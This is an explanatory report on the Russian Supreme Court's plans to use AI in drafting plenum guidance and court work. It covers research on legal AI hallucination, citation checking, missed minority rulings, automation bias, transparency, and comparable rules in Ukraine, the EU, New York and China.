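Kunev's plan to have AI spot where guidance is needed comes closest to addressing the use of AI in drafting guidance, but it concerns the choice of subject, not the wording. A general rule, such as the one on keeping data out of public clouds, could sensibly apply to the Plenum's drafters too. The court could settle the matter by adding one sentence that extends the checks for draft judgments to draft guidance.

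The Concept gives plenum resolutions a larger role after the Plenum adopts them. AI would show judges the relevant guidance while they work on a case and compare their drafts with the Supreme Court's positions. In February Krasnov had told his staff to track systematically how lower courts carry out plenum resolutions, and the software could do some of that tracking before a judge signs the decision. A district judge who overlooks a paragraph of Resolution No. 15 might get a warning. A judge who had read the paragraph and thought it didn't fit the case would get the same warning, so it matters whether judges can dismiss it without explaining why.

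### The Digital Justice system

The AI services are to become part of a larger system called Digital Justice. The courts now use a state system called GAS Pravosudie (the name means "justice"), which can't support everything the Supreme Court wants. On 24 November 2026 the Plenum adopted a bill to replace it, РАПСИ reported. Parliament still has to pass the bill.

The new system would bring the federal courts and the justices of the peace into a single network. It would handle the courts' paperwork, their exchanges with litigants and state bodies, and data security. According to the note to the bill, cases would be digital throughout, and the courts' services would be developed centrally. Krasnov also wants to reduce the technical gap between courts. Justices of the peace in Moscow have had a tool for assembling documents since 2021, while colleagues elsewhere may still be copying from old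 files.

For litigants, the main change would be a connection to Gosuslugi, the portal where Russians deal with most state services. In February, Krasnov proposed that people and companies be required to receive court mail through their accounts there. He expects this to save postage and stop people from deliberately missing hearings. It would be harder for someone who rarely goes online, such as an elderly heir used to registered letters. District courts have already made some of the shift, issuing more than half of their writs of execution (the documents used to enforce a judgment) electronically in the first half of 2026.

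A single system could make the AI more useful. A program needs access to another region's files to point out that Boris has a related case there, and it needs judgments from every level of court to find common reasons for reversals. But a faulty update to a national service could affect every court at once, whereas the damage stays in one region when a regional court's program misreads a date.

When the Plenum adopted the bill, only about seven months remained until the end of the second quarter of 2027, when all courts are supposed to have AI services. The court could meet this deadline by first offering the services separately, as it does in the pilots, and connecting them to Digital Justice later.

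### Prototypes at AI Journey

The Supreme Court showed some of its tools at AI Journey, an event organised by Sber, the group around Sberbank. РАПСИ reported on 1 December 2026 that the court's stand had software for people who want to go to court and software for judges and their staff. The software for judges and staff included prototypes that work with case files, search and analyse the Supreme Court's legal positions, and take over routine tasks.

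These prototypes closely match the uses in the Concept, so the court has at least started to build what it promised in September. But a demonstration is much easier than daily court work, because its organizers can choose a tidy case file, while a district judge has to work with whatever the parties submit, including scanned pages, handwriting and letters with missing dates. The court's press service described what the prototypes could do but reported no test results and gave no date for putting them into use.

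## Is it safe to use AI in writing guidance for every court?

AI is reasonably safe for collecting court rulings if lawyers check for rulings it missed as well as checking the ones it returned. Most of the checks that courts now plan deal with invented rulings and wrong quotations, which are easier to catch than missing rulings.

In July 2025 the Kyiv Court of Appeal overturned a verdict, partly because it contained arbitrary readings of general concepts and pieces of theory generated by ChatGPT. *Правове регулювання ШІ в Україні* (Yan Bernaziuk, 2026), a set of training slides by a judge of Ukraine's Supreme Court, gives the case as an example. Appeals exist to correct this kind of mistake, and this one affected only one case.

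Nobody can appeal a plenum resolution in the same way. Suppose Resolution No. 15 misstated the rule on late claims and Anna lost because of it. The appeal court would compare her judge's decision with the same resolution and find nothing wrong. In practice, only the Plenum could correct the mistake, and it would have to notice it first. Until then, courts would repeat the mistake in every similar case.

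On the other hand, dozens of lawyers read a draft resolution, while often only one person reads a district judge's decision before it comes out. But the lawyers normally see only the rule, not the research behind it.

### Invented and misread sources

Drafters who rely on AI could base a paragraph on rulings that don't exist or that decided a different question. AI is more likely to get a ruling wrong than a statute. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that language models mentioned in their answers to the exam's writing task. The models got 66.9 per cent of the precedents wrong, compared with 14.8 per cent of the laws. This is probably because a particular ruling may appear only once or twice in a model's training data, while an important article of a code appears in thousands of texts.

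Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured how often legal AI systems that use retrieval still make errors. They tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four language models, on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code in French. They split each answer into separate claims and counted the answer as faulty if any claim lacked support.

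The best system, which used GPT-5, gave faulty answers to 8 per cent of the civil code questions and 20 per cent of the data protection ones. The worst systems, built on a small Llama model, failed on nearly half. Most faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim, but a single false sentence is easy to miss among true ones.

The researchers then tried 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. The same GPT-5 system did worse on these, with faults in 23 per cent of answers on data protection and 34 per cent on the civil code. Questions with a false assumption were among the hardest. One example asks how the regulation makes companies submit their assessments to a public registry. The regulation has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. Similarly, if a drafter asks why courts refuse to add heirs who live abroad, the tool may supply reasons even if courts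 don't refuse. It would be safer to ask what courts do when an heir lives abroad.

Even a real source may not support the claim attached to it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, calls invented cases the simplest failure and argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable. A higher court may have overturned the cited ruling, or the ruling may mention the point only in passing.

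In defence of AI, people misread sources too, and they may do so more often. Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 American legal research questions to four AI products in July 2025, and to lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the human lawyers 69 per cent. (At least one of the tested companies was a customer of Vals AI, and companies could withdraw before publication, so the products that stayed in may be better than average.)

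The same test gives reason for caution when using AI to survey a whole country. Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions. For a question about the law of all 50 US states, one product timed out and another gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers got the substance right but cited too few good sources. Russia is easier to survey because it has a single Civil Procedure Code, but the Plenum's drafters still need to know how courts in more than 80 regions apply it.

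This objection is a good reason to open every source before relying on it. Drafters would also have to read rulings they found by hand, so it is a weak reason to avoid AI.

### Will the courts' own AI hallucinate?

РАПСИ summarized Judge Kunev's October speech as a promise that the courts' AI will not hallucinate. Kunev himself said, more cautiously, that a neural network isn't a search engine and makes up an answer when it can't find one, and that the court had planned for this risk from the start.

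The claim is probably wrong as an unqualified prediction. The systems that Das and colleagues tested also worked from official legal texts, and the best of them still made unsupported claims. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better, but the court has published no error rate for its own model. Kunev's actual plan is to expect errors and try to catch them by checking citations, which is much easier to defend.

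The reliability of a citation check depends on the collection used for comparison. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions on Ukrainian law to four commercial models and looked up the statute articles they cited in a collection built from court decisions. When the collection covered about 33,000 decisions, 15 to 21 per cent of the citations appeared to be invented. When it covered 58 million, the figure for the same answers fell to 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. All 54 articles flagged as missing from the smaller collection were real.

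The Russian court could run into the same problem if its checker covers only a small set of approved documents. Judges would get warnings about genuine rulings, and after enough false warnings they would probably stop reading any of them. Even if every citation passed the check, a cited article may have nothing to do with the question, or the legislature may have since repealed it.

The court could also have a second AI check the first. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working through each excerpt in several steps, caught 84.4 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0 per cent. From these two figures we can estimate the share of correct warnings:

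(0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

So about six in ten warnings were false alarms. That is acceptable for a first pass, as long as a person then opens the flagged rulings. The first pass alone would not have been enough to catch every fabrication like the false Supreme Court explanation that reached the court in September.

### The rulings that go missing

Checking the AI's citations can't reveal a ruling it never cited. Such omissions matter more in guidance than in a single case, because the drafters want to know what courts usually do and where they disagree.

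Take Vera, who has asked the court to hold the preliminary hearing without her. Can the judge go straight on to the trial? Suppose that before the Plenum answered this, the drafters had 1,000 rulings on the point. In 970 of them, the court treated such a request as consent to an immediate trial. In the other 30, it decided that the person had agreed to miss only the preliminary hearing. (All these numbers are invented.)

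The drafters have AI sort and summarise the rulings. It recognises 10 of the 30 and puts the other 20 with the majority:

True minority share: 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3 per cent

Share in the summary: 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 per cent

The AI sorted 980 of the 1,000 rulings correctly, an accuracy of 98 per cent, but it found only 10 of the 30 rulings that departed from the majority's rule. Ten look like slips by a few judges, and the drafters might not mention them. Thirty, perhaps from several regions, look more like a real disagreement among judges, which the Plenum is there to settle. The drafters might then side with the minority, or keep the majority's rule and require courts to warn people like Vera, as paragraph 57 does.

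An ordinary source check would find nothing wrong, because the 10 minority rulings exist and the summary describes them correctly. To detect that the AI missed the other 20, someone has to read a random sample of the 990 rulings it placed in the majority.

| Rulings read | Missed rulings found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 65% |
| 100 | 2 | 88% |
| 150 | 3 | 96% |

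If a sample of 150 contained three misplaced rulings, or 2 per cent, that would suggest about 20 in the whole group and a true minority nearer 30 than 10. At ten minutes a ruling, one person could read the sample in 25 hours, or about three working days, which is little time for a text that may stay in force for years.

But if the AI had dropped the 20 rulings altogether, the drafters would have to sample from the original 1,000, because the 20 wouldn't be in the AI's majority group. They could also test the tool beforehand by finding a dozen minority rulings by hand and checking how many it reports. If it reports only four, they would know it had missed most of them.

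*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to summaries of witness testimony. It treats errors as inherent in AI summaries and focuses on helping reviewers find omissions and unsupported claims.

AI is the better tool for finding examples of minority rulings. A clerk with time to read only 100 of the 1,000 rulings would find about three, while the AI found ten. But if the clerk picks the rulings at random, the sample shows more accurately how divided the courts are, because three in 100 is the right proportion and the AI's ten in 1,000 is too low. A clerk who just reads the first 100 search results loses this advantage. It makes sense to have the AI summarize all the rulings and a clerk read a random sample.

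None of this helps if the 1,000 rulings were a poor selection, for example because some regions' courts publish less. Over time, the Concept's software may also reduce the disagreement that surveys find, because a judge it warns about departing from the Supreme Court's positions is less likely to write another minority ruling. The drafters will have trouble telling how much of the decline comes from real agreement among judges and how much from the software.

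### Do people check what a machine proposes?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it carefully. A drafter who receives a tidy summary late in the week may edit its style without checking its conclusions.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied AI advice on a real type of court work. A court enters a default judgment against a person who never responded to the claim. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each request for a default judgment in a debt case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment, and that in 10 per cent the court should have awarded less.

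The researchers then built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and links each recommendation to a quotation or table in the case file. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster than those who worked alone. People can therefore use AI advice without getting careless overall, at least when the advice links directly to the evidence.

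An average can hide the most harmful cases, in which a student who would have been right alone followed bad advice. The students also had more time than court staff do. A bigger difference for guidance is that the assistant worked through a fixed list of requirements in a file of about 55 pages. A link to the file lets the reader check what the AI found, but it doesn't reveal a ruling the AI overlooked.

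The kind of help AI gives also seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Drafters might do best reading the original rulings with the relevant passages highlighted by AI.

Some evidence also suggests that judges are hard to sway. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research, mostly American, on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. So far, these estimates have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions, and judges often override them.

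This is the best reply to the worry about automation bias, but it applies less well to drafting guidance. A judge who receives a risk score has also seen the defendant and may already have an opinion, while a drafter who receives a summary of 1,000 rulings usually has nothing to compare it with. Frequent overrides also don't prove careful checking, and the review found little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

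One remedy is to change the order of work. Drafters can read a small sample and write down their own impression before they see the AI's summary, so that they can compare the two. They can also use AI after they have written a draft. According to Bernaziuk, Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court of England and Wales, uses a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot to look for inconsistencies in judgments he has already drafted. AI used this way can still give bad advice, but it doesn't determine which evidence the drafter sees.

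### Secrecy about the tool

Outsiders can't repeat the drafters' search or tell whose views the tool might reflect while the court keeps the tool and the collection of documents to itself. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Human Judges?* (2024), an essay on the Russian debate, discusses a Moscow thesis by Danil Drozd, who argues that judicial AI always reflects outside opinions, whether those of its developers or of the scholars whose work it learned from.

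Drozd would still allow AI in courts, but he wants people with conflicting interests to develop it together so that no single group controls its values. Courts would also have to disclose that they use it and how much, both in advance and in the decision. The essay is more sceptical and doubts that the principles of justice can be adapted to AI judges any time soon. Both discuss AI that decides cases. AI used to write guidance has less power over any one person, but its developers' assumptions could affect many more people.

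Lawyers can judge a resolution's legal reasoning by its text. They don't need to know which database the drafters searched to see whether paragraph 29 is right about missing heirs, and courts have never published the names of the clerks who found the rulings. The text is a weaker basis for judging a rule that rests on what most courts do.

A short note attached to each resolution would deal with most of this. It could name the tool and its version, the collection searched and the date of the search, and give the number of rulings from each region and how many of them a person read. The court could publish this without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

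### What other countries would allow

Ukraine's rules come closest to answering this question. Article 16 of its code of judicial ethics lets judges use AI if the use is legal, doesn't affect their independence or impartiality, and doesn't involve assessing evidence or making decisions. An official commentary from March 2026 adds that AI may not interpret the law. Under these rules, a judge could apparently use AI to collect rulings for general guidance, but having it propose the guidance's explanation of the law would be hard to justify.

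The Supreme Court of Ukraine's *Administrative Order of the Head of the Office of the Supreme Court* (2025) sets separate rules for court staff. In force since December 2025, it lets them use AI to summarise case law in order to keep it uniform, which is very close to what Gorshkov described in Moscow. Staff must check every quotation and reference against the original and tell recipients that AI helped to create the document.

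The Supreme Court of Ukraine's draft *Regulation on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, from June 2026, keeps this permission and adds stricter checks. Staff who use AI to summarise large numbers of decisions would have to test whether the result is representative, and stop relying on it if it systematically ignores relevant legal positions. With a large enough sample, that test would find the 20 missing rulings. The draft would also ban tools that secretly filter or rank legal arguments relevant to a fair trial, and require a register of approved systems, which can include the model and version.

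The draft requires less public disclosure than the current order. The current order requires the court's office to publish a report on how it uses AI, including the results and risks. The draft allows but does not require the office to prepare an internal report and publish some general information, and the register stays internal by default.

Russia's Concept expects AI to produce a large share of procedural drafts, while both Ukrainian texts forbid staff to have AI automatically draft judgments. Ukraine is therefore more relaxed about AI in guidance than in individual cases. This is reasonable, since the rulings are already public and no one's case depends directly on the summary, but it applies a lighter rule to the use in which a mistake would spread furthest.

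Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025) reports that the New York courts' interim policy for judges and staff recognises AI as useful for summarising long documents and datasets, but warns that its output can be biased or entirely fabricated.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, according to *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчих тенденцій*, by the research service of Ukraine's parliament. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk and allows high-risk systems if they meet a list of requirements. High-risk systems include AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts.

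Collecting rulings for general guidance fits the first half of that description but not the second, because guidance doesn't address the concrete facts of a case. The Act also exempts some purely preparatory tasks. A European supreme court could therefore probably use AI as the Plenum did, and might not have to meet the high-risk requirements. It would be strange if a tool that researched one inheritance dispute faced stricter rules than one that helped write the guidance for all such disputes. Courts have some time to work this out, since the Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 and EU lawmakers then moved to postpone them to December 2027.

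China's Supreme People's Court also issues general guidance, known as judicial interpretations, so the question is a practical one there. In December 2022 the court issued opinions on AI in the judicial field, which *The Problems of Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Judicial System*, by Zagotovkin and Rilsky, lists among its sources. The opinions treat AI as an assistant whose results are for reference only. Judges can choose whether to use AI and remain responsible for decisions. One aim is more consistent judgments. Using AI to collect rulings for an interpretation would fit this approach, although the opinions are mainly about handling cases and running courts.

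According to Чудесенко (2025), in *Использование технологии искусственного интеллекта в процессе судопроизводства*, the Chinese court announced in 2016 that judges must consult an AI system before ruling and explain in writing if they disagree with it. This claim is hard to reconcile with the judge's freedom under the 2022 opinions, so it's best treated with caution.

In 2024, China's top court opened a national database of vetted cases, which judges must search when deciding a case, and launched a legal language model called Faxin. Vetting keeps invented rulings out of the database, but it also means the court chooses which rulings judges will find there, so a researcher who wanted to know how often lower courts disagree would have to look elsewhere.
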